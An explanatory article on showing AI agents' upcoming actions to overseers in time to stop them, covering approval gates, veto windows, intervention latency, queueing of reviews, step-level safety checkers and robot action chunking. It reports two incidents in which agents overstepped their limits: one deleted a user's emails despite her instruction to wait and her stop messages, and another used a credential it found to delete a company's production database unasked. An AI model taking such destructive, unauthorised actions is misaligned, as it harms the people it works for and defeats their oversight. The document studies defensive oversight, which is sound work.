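# Showing an AI agent's next actions in advance so that overseers can intervene in time

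## What it means for an agent to commit to an action and show it first

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as moving a robot arm, running commands on a computer or sending email. Many agents choose an action, or a sequence of actions, some time before carrying it out. The gap may last milliseconds or days. During this gap, software can show the upcoming actions to an overseer, a person or automatic checker with the power to stop, change or approve them. A preview is the overseer's view of actions that have not yet run.

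In the 1970s, engineers were already thinking about having undersea robots show their next actions before taking them. Language agents have since brought this arrangement to ordinary office computers. An overseer can use a preview to stop an action only if they understand it in time and have a control that works. Two incidents from 2026 show how easily this fails.

### Two deletions in 2026

OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that it is most useful when it has access to everything, including the user's inbox, calendar, files and chat apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, used it on her email. She had tried it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without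 permission*. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", an instruction Willison (2026) reproduced from her posts.

The real inbox was much bigger than the test one. By Yue's account, its size triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary so that the conversation still fits within what the model can read. The summary left out her instruction. The agent began running deletion commands, which appeared in the chat on her phone, one of them with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:03 it was still going, and she was typing "STOP OPENCLAW". She had to run to the computer that hosted it to stop it. This is Yue's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is worded more cautiously,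 with the agent having reportedly "tried to delete" her emails.

Yue did have something close to a preview, because she could read the commands, and "trash EVERYTHING" is easy to understand. It hardly matters whether each line appeared just before or just after its command ran, because the agent didn't wait for her. She lacked a gate, a point where the agent waits and the action runs only if the overseer approves it. She thought she had one, but it was only a sentence in the conversation, and it stopped working when the model forgot that sentence. A better display would have changed nothing here. A gate in the software around the model would have held the first deletion regardless of what the model had forgotten, and so would a stop command that worked from a phone.

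The second case had no preview. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses, and in April its founder, Jeremy Crane, described the case in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it deleted the company's production database, the live one customers depend on, in nine seconds. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent had been doing a routine job in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until its hosting company, Railway, recovered the data.

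Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published the request itself. The agent had found an access token on the developer's machine, one with rights to everything in the account, and used it to send a single instruction to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The instruction was to delete a storage volume, which it identified only by a string beginning 3d2c42fb. Railway's API carried it out at once, as its documentation warned it would; in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had to quote that warning to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April. (Deletions through the API now stay reversible for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).)

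If something had held that request and shown it to Crane, he would have seen the word "volumeDelete" and a string of characters. The string does not show whether the volume belongs to staging or production, which is what the agent got wrong. In its explanation afterwards, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would stay inside staging. An explanation that a model writes after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action, but this one fits what happened. Even without knowing which environment was affected, a developer who saw a deletion in the middle of a credentials fix would probably have stopped to ask why. If the preview had also included the name of the database and the word "production", it is hard to imagine anyone approving the deletion.

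Deciding where to put the gate is the harder problem. Railway's dashboard already let users review staged changes before they took effect, but the agent didn't use the dashboard. Only a gate on commands leaving the developer's machine, or one at the API, would have intercepted the request. No one could have intervened during Crane's nine seconds, because nothing appeared before the request went out and it couldn't be cancelled once Railway's server had accepted it.

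### From observation to action

An agent works in a loop. It takes in an observation, chooses an action, carries it out, and then observes the result. For a robot arm, the observation is typically a camera image together with the joint positions, the action is a set of motor commands, and the loop repeats after a fraction of a second. In many robots, the model now predicts a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, from a single observation, and the robot carries out some of the chunk before observing again.

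A language agent's observation is text, consisting of the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the output of whatever ran last. The model responds with more text, which may include a tool call, a structured request to run a command, call an API or start another program. The model cannot delete a file by itself. A surrounding program reads the tool call, executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model then continues. Passi and Singh (2026) call this surrounding program the action layer in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology lab.

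This division of labour is convenient for an overseer because a tool call is only text until the action layer runs it. Software can hold that text for a second or a week before it has any effect. The same division explains what happened to Yue. The model's only input is the text it is given, so an instruction that is dropped from that text no longer affects what the model does.

The overseer is outside this loop and interacts with it only occasionally. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe the general pattern, which engineers call human supervisory control, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. The person deals with a computer through displays and controls, and the computer deals with the task through sensors and actuators. The person therefore judges the task by what the display shows. In the PocketOS case, a display that showed only the raw request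 would have given a volume number and nothing about what the volume contained.

Showing more actions in advance makes it harder for an agent to adapt. An agent that chooses one action per turn can show only that action. To show ten, it must choose all ten based on what it knows now, and by the sixth the cup may have moved or the file may turn out not to exist. The agent can then continue with an outdated plan, or change the plan and make the preview wrong. Most design choices for robots and language agents involve this tradeoff.

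### Predicted, intended and committed actions

A display of "what happens next" can mean three quite different things, and an overseer who mixes them up will trust the wrong ones.

A predicted action is a forecast. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an aircraft warning system that combines the plane's position, altitude and flight path with a terrain database and alerts the pilots to a possible collision. The system extrapolates a collision that the pilots do not intend, and its forecast may be wrong because a pilot is about to turn.

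An intended action is one that the agent has put in its plan. When an email agent writes that its third step will be to archive old newsletters, this is more than an outsider's forecast, because the plan will shape what the agent does. But the plan doesn't guarantee the action. Agents revise their plans as they run into errors and missing information, as Passi and Singh point out, so the email agent may be doing something else by the third step. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent finally does.

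A committed action will run unless someone stops it. Suppose a robot's model produces a chunk of actions, and the robot sends the first half-second of motor commands to its controller and won't read its camera again until they finish. Those commands are committed. The remaining actions in the chunk, which the robot will discard when it next reads its camera, are only predictions, even though the same model produced them at the same time and they look identical on a screen.

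Only a committed action gives an overseer something definite to approve or cancel. Stopping a predicted action may have no effect, because the agent might never have taken it. An agent that has only stated an intention is still free to do something else after the overseer approves. Strictly speaking, an action waiting for approval is not yet committed, since it will not run without that approval. The agent has already fixed exactly which action it would take, and the approval commits it to that action.

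### Four positions for an overseer

An overseer can approve an action before it runs, cancel it within a set time, watch it run and interrupt it, or review it afterwards. The quickest way to tell which role an overseer actually has is to ask what happens if they do nothing.

| Position | If the overseer does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve first (a gate) | The action never runs | A missile battery that fires only when the operator consents |
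| Cancel in time (a veto window) | The action runs when the time is up | The same battery in automatic mode |
| Watch and interrupt | The action carries on | Yue reading deletion commands on her phone |
| Review afterwards | The action has already run | Crane working out what had happened to his database |

The first two come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The report sets out ten levels of automation, which Inagaki gives in a shorter wording that Sheridan published in 1992. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at levels 2 to 4 it only offers options or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At levels 7 to 9 it acts first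 and informs the human afterwards, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and if the computer decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

The scale has no level for watching an action and interrupting it, probably because each level describes a single decision, which either has or has not gone ahead, whereas an agent that deletes email in a loop can be halfway through. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as guidance on design.

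Inagaki puts the boundary of human authority between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 the human remains the final authority, but from level 6 on that may no longer hold. A human can say no at both levels, but at level 6 the veto gives them the last word only if they are looking at the screen, understand it and respond before the time runs out. Otherwise the system treats their silence as consent and goes ahead with the action.

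The Patriot air-defence missile system has two modes, according to Cummings and colleagues. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. Crews typically left it in automatic. In March and April 2003 Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and between those incidents an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had targeted him. Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to identify the false targets that the radar was known to produce and also establish whether an aircraft was friendly. The Army admitted that it had no training standard for the system and no clear procedures for the automatic mode. These cases therefore show that a veto can be of little use to the operator who holds it, but not how much a longer window alone would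 have helped.

A veto window is sometimes safer than a gate. Inagaki gives the example of a combat aircraft heading for the ground. The computer warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and pulls up itself. Inagaki places this at level 6. A gate could be fatal here, because a pilot who has blacked out cannot approve anything. The default action saves the pilot in this case, whereas the Patriot's default action kills people if it is wrong. The choice between a gate and a veto window therefore depends on whether acting or not acting would be worse when nobody answers. Deleting a database without an answer is clearly worse than leaving it alone, so that action should have a gate.

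But veto windows can save time. Inagaki and colleagues simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant with the automation at levels 5, 6 and 7, and level 6, which gives the overseer a veto window, had the shortest expected completion time. A simulation of one procedure is weak evidence for a general rule, but people tolerate veto windows because the work does not stop each time the overseer is busy. Passi and Singh similarly argue that language agents lose much of their practical value if the user has to review every action.

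### What a builder or a judge of such a system has to find out

Anyone building a preview system, or deciding whether to rely on one, first needs to know its lookahead, which is how far ahead the preview reaches. This is measured in seconds for a robot and usually in steps for a language agent. If the lookahead is too short, harm may follow before anyone can respond, but if it is too long, the preview fills up with actions the agent will never take.

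Lookahead has to be judged against intervention latency, the time from when an action appears to when a stop takes effect. This latency includes more than human reaction time. Yue had understood the problem by 6:01, when she typed "Do not do that", and most of the time after that went to reaching a machine where her command to stop would work. The stop must also take effect before the last preventable step, the latest point at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. The PocketOS case had only one step, so a stop would have had to take effect before it.

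Sheridan and Verplank assumed that a human would judge the agent's proposed actions, but a second program could also do it. A program can check far more actions than a person can, and faster, but it has its own blind spots. Passi and Singh argue that a way to pause the agent is useless to a person who cannot follow its actions or recognise when to step in. They also warn that organisations give this job to users who lack the time or authority to do it, and who then take the blame for failures that others helped cause.

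Finally, an overseer needs to know whether the action that runs is the one they saw. An agent may show a sensible plan and then depart from it. The action may also change after approval, which calls for binding, a check at the moment of release that the action is still the one the overseer approved. Even an unchanged command can have different effects depending on the data it uses. OpenClaw's command to trash everything not on a keep list would spare the right items if the list were complete but trash everything if it were empty, and an overseer who approved the text would not necessarily know which would happen.

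## Working out how much time an intervention needs

A preview helps an overseer only if it appears early enough for them to intervene. How early depends on the intervention latency, which a builder can estimate by splitting it into five parts and timing each one.

Showing is the time the software takes to display the action in a form the overseer can read. Noticing lasts until the overseer looks at it, and judging lasts until they decide it should not run. Sending covers pressing the button and getting the signal to the machine that carries out the actions. Coming to rest covers whatever has to happen after the signal arrives. For example, a robot arm has to brake, and a program may have to undo a half-finished change. Sending was the slow part for Yue, who had to run to another computer.

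latency = showing + noticing + judging + sending + coming to rest

Suppose the agent's software releases a preview at time p and the action starts at time a. Let the latency L be the time from the preview's release until a stop takes effect. Without a gate to hold the action back, the overseer can prevent it only if p + L is no later than a. The lookahead for that action, a − p, must therefore be at least L. A veto window must also last at least L.

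With an approval gate, an action starts when the overseer approves it rather than at a fixed time, so a slow overseer delays the work but can still prevent the harm.

Some actions cause harm only some time after they start. Stopping a robot arm halfway through a swing may still save the person standing at the end of it, so a should be the last moment at which a stop prevents the harm. For a deletion that takes effect at once, a is the start of the action. If the lookahead is shorter than L, the overseer learns what is happening but cannot intervene in time. Zhu and Cai (2026) write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an agent that asks only after committing an irreversible action offers "notification rather than control".

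Published incidents include failures of both the lookahead and the stop. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 695 reports of AI systems that failed the people who used or encountered them. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. PocketOS's nine-second deletion is one of these, and 54 of the 60 involved agents working largely on their own. In another 42, somebody tried to stop the system or hand the task to a human and failed. These include Yue's case and one in which an Australian telecoms company's bot kept dispatching field technicians in error while staff tried to stop it. More lookahead could have helped in the first category, but it does little when the stop control doesn't work. The counts cover only incidents recorded in two public databases, and Wang and colleagues don't treat them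 as rates.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) contains an older, coarser checklist of four "timely intervention indicators": the delay between an AI's output and its effect, to the nearest order of magnitude; how observable the system is, from 0 to 5; how much attention people pay to it; and how easily an operator can correct a problem, from 0 to 5. The delay is the time available, and the other three affect the latency. Because a score from 0 to 5 can't be subtracted from a delay in seconds, the checklist can identify a hopeless arrangement but can't show that any other one works. Recording attention is still useful, because someone who reads a log once a day may take up to 24 hours to notice a problem, and a better display won't shorten that.

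### How long people take

The best measurements come from driving research, in which a car that has been steering itself asks its driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. The review counts takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This time covers noticing, judging and starting to send the intervention.

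In a meta-analysis of 520 cases, drivers' takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. The top of that range is a bit misleading. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reused the data to train a predictive model, found only one value above 8.7 seconds and dropped it as an outlier. But each value is an average over the drivers in one experimental condition, so individual drivers must vary more than these figures suggest.

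Takeover time depends a good deal on circumstances. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. In another, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds, and older drivers took 4.33. Takeovers averaged only 1.14 seconds in four manufacturers' reports on real cars, possibly because the test drivers were expecting to step in. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that one study recorded takeovers lasting from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

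Wang and Zhou's own data help with the final part of the latency, coming to rest. They collected recordings from ordinary drivers whose cars steered and braked themselves under supervision. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its automation switched off. They measured the danger as time to collision, the time until impact if both vehicles keep their current speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, its lowest value was smaller in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, time to collision reached its lowest point on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, so the situation kept getting worse after the driver had taken control. Many drivers had begun to brake or steer before the automation switched off, so the 1.2 seconds leaves out part of their response.

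If the deadline for intervening is set at the average reaction time, about half of overseers will miss it. Liang and colleagues define the time a car should allow as the expected takeover time plus a buffer. Across ten studies that recommended a figure, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended buffer was another 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. Allowing much more time than this seems to make things worse, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

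It is unclear how well this carries over to supervising a software agent. Drivers have years of practice in reading the road, but someone reviewing a command may need to find out what "3d2c42fb" refers to before they can judge it. Two or three seconds is probably close to the minimum a person needs, and it applies only to a preview they can understand at a glance.

### How long machines take

Factory safety engineers have worked with a version of the latency rule for decades, except that they express it as a distance. Consider a light curtain, a set of beams that stops a machine when someone reaches through it. If the curtain is too close to the blades, a hand arrives before they stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard ISO 13855, defines the separation distance as the minimum that prevents this. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning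 of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

K is the speed of the approaching body, 1,600 mm a second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm. T is the overall response time, from when the sensor reacts until the machine is safe. D (written DDS in the standard) allows for how far a hand can get past the sensor before triggering it, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and worn brakes.

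If a machine takes 0.5 seconds to become safe, a hand moving at 2,000 mm a second covers a metre in that time. Pilz explains that once the result exceeds 500 mm, the engineer may use the walking speed instead, which gives 800 mm, plus the two allowances. If the machine is moving, the engineer must also add the distance it travels while stopping. For example, an arm moving at a metre a second travels another 300 mm if its controls take 0.1 seconds to respond and it then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds.

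T includes no time for noticing or judging, because a sensor triggers the stop. If the factory replaced the curtain with a colleague who held a stop button and took 2.72 seconds to react, the average for drivers, a person walking towards the blades would cover more than five metres before the blades stopped. An emergency stop button is still worth having, but nobody should rely on it being fast enough.

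Robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. Its first part covers emergency, protective and normal stops, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Robotics*. Both parts also deal with speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot adjusts its speed or path to keep the required distance from people. The consultancy IBF Solutions lists this among the types of human–robot collaboration in the second part. With the same brakes, halving the robot's speed halves the braking time and cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

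Stopping time depends on the robot's speed, load and posture, so a builder has to measure it on the actual machine. According to Pilz, engineers following ISO 13855 take ten measurements and use the longest. Anyone timing a language agent's stop command could sensibly do the same, while the model is busy and the network is slow.

The time counted should also include how long the system takes to become safe, which can be later than the moment it stops responding. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the Act leaves open who may order a halt and what follows if the halt comes too late. A robot arm that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil has halted in an unsafe state. Stopping a data migration halfway may be worse than finishing it or never starting it.

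### A robot that moves in half-second chunks

Suppose a robot carries out 50 actions a second and its model predicts them in chunks of 25, so each chunk lasts half a second. The preview appears as the first action starts, and the robot runs the whole chunk unless somebody stops it. The values here are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple.

A person who needs 1.6 seconds, which is quick compared with the driving studies, can't stop any of these actions, because the last one starts 0.48 seconds after the preview appears. To give this person a chance to stop the first action, the robot would have to show it 80 actions in advance.

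An automatic checker that needs 0.3 seconds, including the time the arm takes to stop, does better. The first 15 actions start before the stop takes effect, but the checker can prevent the last 10. It can't prevent a dangerous movement among the first 15, however accurate it is.

Alternatively, a gate can make the robot hold each chunk until the overseer has checked it. The overseer can then check all 25 actions before any of them run, but the camera image they are based on will be older by the time they do.

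| Overseer | Actions it can stop without a gate | Age of the image at the last action if the robot holds the chunk | Share of time the arm moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, 0.3 s | 10 of 25 | 0.78 s | 63% |
| Person, 1.6 s | 0 of 25 | 2.08 s | 24% |

With no check, the image would be 0.48 seconds old at the last action. (The table ignores the time the model needs to compute a chunk, and it slightly overstates the hold, since an arm already waiting doesn't have to brake.) An extra 0.3 seconds may be harmless if the robot is folding a towel on a table. If it is reaching for a cup that slides at 20 cm a second, its reach will be off by 6 cm. The robot can avoid the pauses by having the checker examine the next chunk while the current one runs, but the image used to compute the next chunk will still be old when the arm carries out that chunk.

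Holding every chunk for a person to review is impractical. The arm would spend three-quarters of its time waiting, and the reviewer would have to make a decision every two seconds all day. Human approval makes sense for larger units, such as a whole task, or before a risky action, such as picking up a knife.

### When requests queue for one reviewer

We have assumed so far that the overseer is free when the action appears. A person who approves tool calls for several agents is often busy, so the request waits for their attention. This wait counts as part of the time taken to notice the action, and it can easily become the largest part of the latency.

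The simplest model for this is the M/M/1 queue. It has one reviewer who takes requests in order of arrival and never takes a break. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. The time each review takes also varies at random, following an exponential distribution, which means many short reviews and a few long ones. No request gives up and leaves, and the queue has been running long enough to settle down. If the reviewer can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the mean time from a request's arrival to the decision is

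W = 1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs 40 seconds on average can handle 90 requests an hour. At 60 requests an hour, the average delay, W, is 1/30 of an hour, or 2 minutes. At 80 requests an hour, it is 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes. A third more requests triples the delay, even though reviews still take 40 seconds on average and the reviewer still has spare time. At 90 requests an hour, the delay keeps growing.

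The average is again a poor guide to the slow cases. In this model, one request in twenty waits about three times the average or longer, which is 6 minutes at the lower rate and 18 at the higher. If these requests passed through a gate, the agents would lose that time. With a five-minute veto window instead, about 8% of all requests would run before the reviewer reached a decision at 60 requests an hour, and 43% would at 80. A builder who tested the window in a quiet week would not see this increase.

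Real queues will differ from this one. If every review took exactly 40 seconds, the mean delay at 80 requests an hour would drop from 6 minutes to 3 minutes 20 seconds. Agents that wait for an answer before sending anything else send fewer requests when the queue is long, so the formula overestimates the delay for a handful of agents. It underestimates the delay when requests come in bursts, which is likely if many agents start work at nine in the morning or run into the same fault. The model also assumes that the reviewer is as careful with the eightieth request as with the first, which is optimistic.

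Adding a second reviewer who shares the same queue cuts the mean time at 80 requests an hour to about 50 seconds. If a program can safely clear a quarter of those requests instead, the mean time for a single reviewer falls back to 2 minutes.

### The last preventable step

With a language agent it is often easier to count in steps than in seconds. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, published in October, trained a checker that examines each proposed action before it runs and then lets it continue, asks a question or stops it. Earlier checkers learned from labels that marked a run or a step as unsafe. The StepSafe labels also mark when an intervention makes sense, using three landmarks for every unsafe run:

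- the signal, the first step at which the risk is visible
- the boundary, the step that breaks the rules
- the last preventable step, which may be the boundary itself or come later

In a hypothetical case, an agent has the job of tidying a test database. At step 3 it starts searching the machine for a password with wider rights, which is the signal. At step 5 it uses the password to move the production database to the trash, which crosses the boundary. At step 8 it empties the trash. Someone can still recover the data until then, so step 8 is the last preventable step. At PocketOS, a single request crossed the boundary and was also the last preventable step.

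During training, the checker earns a score for each answer, and the score depends on the stage the agent has reached:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if harm is still some steps away | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
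| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking a question scores best while an innocent explanation is still possible. The score then falls, and by the last step at which the harm can be prevented, asking scores as low as letting the action run. This is a little odd, because a question also pauses the task, which would delay the harm at least until somebody answered.

The top row penalises a premature stop as heavily as a missed violation because harmful and harmless tasks often begin identically. Reading a customer file may be the start of a leak or of a report that the manager requested. Gu and colleagues built 512 pairs of runs that match exactly up to the boundary and then differ in a single element, such as a permission or a recipient. A checker that raises an alarm on any shared step stops both runs. It has no evidence at that point to tell them apart, even though the alarm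 may look farsighted in the harmful run.

The researchers tested two sizes of StepSafe, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on recorded runs from five safety benchmarks. The comparison included StepGuard, the strongest earlier open checker, and AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, two checkers designed to judge whole runs.

| Checker | Unsafe runs stopped in time | Safe runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion | 72.4% | 20.0% |
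| StepSafe, 8 billion | 78.3% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard | 67.3% | 21.5% |
| AgentDoG | 91.8% | 58.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 17.5% |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent catch nearly every unsafe run because they stop most runs. StepSafe has a better balance than the other open checkers, though the two large commercial models at the bottom do better still. StepSafe's false alarms would still be hard to tolerate. The percentages count a safe run as stopped if the checker intervened at any step, so the rate per action is lower, but that makes no difference to a user whose task has halted. If 10 out of 1,000 runs were unsafe, the smaller StepSafe would stop about 7 of them, along with 198 of the 990 safe runs.

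Measuring against the last preventable step also identifies checkers that flag problems too late. Qwen3Guard, a general content filter, flagged 43.7% of the unsafe runs but only 24.4% in time. Counting every flag regardless of timing would have made it look almost twice as useful.

A GPT-5.6 model proposed the landmarks and a second language model checked them. Gu and colleagues ranked 14 checkers by the timed results and again by the benchmarks' original safe and unsafe labels, and the two rankings were almost identical. The landmarks are therefore unlikely to be badly wrong overall, but any particular one could still be in the wrong place. The runs are also short, with few actions before the harm, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works for hours.

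All these results depend on the agent waiting for the checker. In unsafe runs, the smaller StepSafe first intervened exactly at the last preventable step in 29.7% of cases, one step earlier in 29.4%, and two or more steps earlier in 19.5%. In the rest, it intervened too late or never. If the agent didn't wait but took a step every 2 seconds, and the checker and its stop together needed 5 seconds, the checker would have to intervene at least three steps before the last preventable one. The interventions that Gu and colleagues count as well timed, about three-quarters of those that came soon enough to prevent the harm, would then take effect too late. Only some of those they count as too early would still work.

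## Finding out which robot actions are already committed

The robot in the half-second example carried out every action it predicted, but many robots discard the later part of each chunk. An overseer therefore needs to know where the committed part ends.

### From one observation to a second of motion

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, describe a typical arrangement. Their two-armed robot uses π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which means that it turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. In its simplest form, the cycle goes like this:

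1. The robot takes camera images and reads its joint positions.
2. The model predicts 50 actions, one for every 20 milliseconds, so the chunk covers one second. This number, 50, is the prediction horizon.
3. The robot carries out the first 25 actions without using any new images. This number, 25, is the execution horizon.
4. The robot discards the other 25 actions, takes new images and predicts again.

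Chunking, or predicting several actions together, became popular in 2023. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a method for teaching two-armed robots from human demonstrations, with popularising it. Diffusion Policy, from the same year, produces a chunk by starting with random numbers and refining them into a sequence of movements. Both methods use chunks because a model that chooses a new action every 20 milliseconds may keep switching between two good ways of doing the job. Large models are also too slow to run that often.

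In Black and colleagues' cycle, half of the predicted actions are committed, but the share can be much smaller. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) ran a model that predicted a chunk of 50 actions, of which the robot carried out six. At 33 milliseconds per action, a display of the whole chunk would have covered 1.65 seconds, but only the first 0.2 seconds were committed.

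The discarded part still has some value as a forecast, although *When to Switch* (2026) reports that errors grow toward the end of a chunk. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compared the discarded part of each chunk with what the next chunk proposed for the same moments. The two usually agreed in successful runs but often diverged in failing ones. So the forecast tends to be poor when the robot is failing, which is when an overseer most needs it.

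ACT introduced a method in which the robot predicts so often that several chunks overlap, and it carries out the average of their actions for each moment. This average may not match the action in any of the chunks, so a preview of any one chunk may be slightly wrong from the start.

The model's output doesn't show which actions are committed, because it is the same 50 actions whatever the robot does with them. A builder has to look at the control software, or record which chunk each action came from and when that chunk became available. A display can then draw the committed part of the path as a solid line and the rest as a faint one.

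### Computing the next chunk while the arm moves

In the cycle above, the robot stands still after its 25th action while the model computes. The pause helps an overseer because no actions are committed during it, but it makes the robot perform worse. Li and colleagues had a robot arm pick cubes from a conveyor belt with an execution horizon of ten actions. Versions that paused succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 60–75% for versions that kept moving.

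To keep moving, the robot must start computing the next chunk of actions before it finishes the current one. Until the new chunk is ready, it can only carry out actions from the old one. If computing takes 100 milliseconds and the robot carries out 50 actions a second, it will carry out five old actions before the new chunk is ready.

The new chunk may not continue smoothly from those actions. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk moves the arm above an obstacle and the new one moves it below, so the arm jerks if the robot switches between them halfway. Their method, real-time chunking, borrows a technique from image software for filling in a missing part of a photograph to match the rest. It freezes the five actions that will run during the delay and makes the model fill in a chunk that continues from them.

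The following 20 actions also overlap with the old chunk, and the method pulls them towards their old values. Its formula gives the pull a weight of 1 for the five frozen actions, 0.88 for the sixth, 0.21 for the fifteenth and almost 0 for the 25th. A weight is the strength of the pull, not the chance that an action will stay the same. The last 25 actions have no old values to match. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) calls the three regions the committed prefix, the soft-conditioning window and the free tail.

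With a steady delay of 100 milliseconds, the timeline runs as follows:

- **0 ms:** The robot takes an image and starts computing. Five actions from the old chunk are fixed and will start at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 ms.
- **100 ms:** The new chunk is ready. The moments for its first five actions have passed, so the robot continues with the sixth.
- **500 ms:** The robot has carried out 20 actions from the new chunk. It takes another image and starts computing again, while the next five actions run.
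- **600 ms:** Another chunk takes over. The last 20 actions of the previous one never run.

Five actions are committed when computing starts, but the number changes constantly. When a new chunk takes over at 100 ms, the next 25 actions will run unless somebody stops them. Only five of these are left by 500 ms, and none just before 600 ms. A display that always marks the same number of actions as committed will be wrong most of the time.

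Real-time chunking doesn't give the overseer extra time either. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, so the sixth action runs with no preview. A checker that needs 0.3 seconds can prevent only the last ten of the 25 actions, as in the earlier example.

Even the number of frozen actions depends on a forecast. The software predicts that the next computation will take as long as the longest of the last ten delays. If the computation takes 140 milliseconds instead of the predicted 100, seven old actions run, two more than the software froze.

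Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and folding laundry, in 480 trials that took 28 hours of robot time. The normal delay was about six actions, and adding 100 or 200 milliseconds raised it to about 11 or 16. With real-time chunking, the robot's rate of progress didn't fall at the longer delays, while a robot that paused between chunks became steadily slower. Averaging overlapping chunks, as ACT does, made the arms shake so badly at both longer delays that it triggered the robot's protective stop. Each combination of task, method and delay had only ten trials, but real-time chunking was also the least sensitive to delay in a simulated benchmark of 12 fast-moving tasks, with 2,048 runs per setting. The method increased computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

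These experiments measured how well the robot worked and did not test whether anyone could stop it. A robot that tolerates long delays can use a bigger model on a distant computer. The drawback for an overseer is that, at a delay of 16 actions, the robot moves for about a third of a second before it can respond to a new image.

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) describes a later version that removes the extra computing time by training the model to continue from a fixed prefix of frozen actions. This version ignores the rest of the old chunk, so those remaining actions may be a worse guide to what comes next.

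### Turning a chunk into something a person can judge

A chunk is a table of numbers, typically changes in joint angles or gripper position. Nobody can tell from 50 rows of these numbers that the arm will hit a glass.

The first step is to turn the numbers into a path. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) does this with forward kinematics, which calculates the gripper's position from the robot's joint angles. But an arm doesn't follow its commands exactly, because it lags behind them and is already moving when a new one arrives. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts this response from the arm's recent motion, treating the gripper as if it were pulled toward each target by a damped spring. The prediction also includes whatever the gripper is carrying, which a line through the gripper's positions would leave out.

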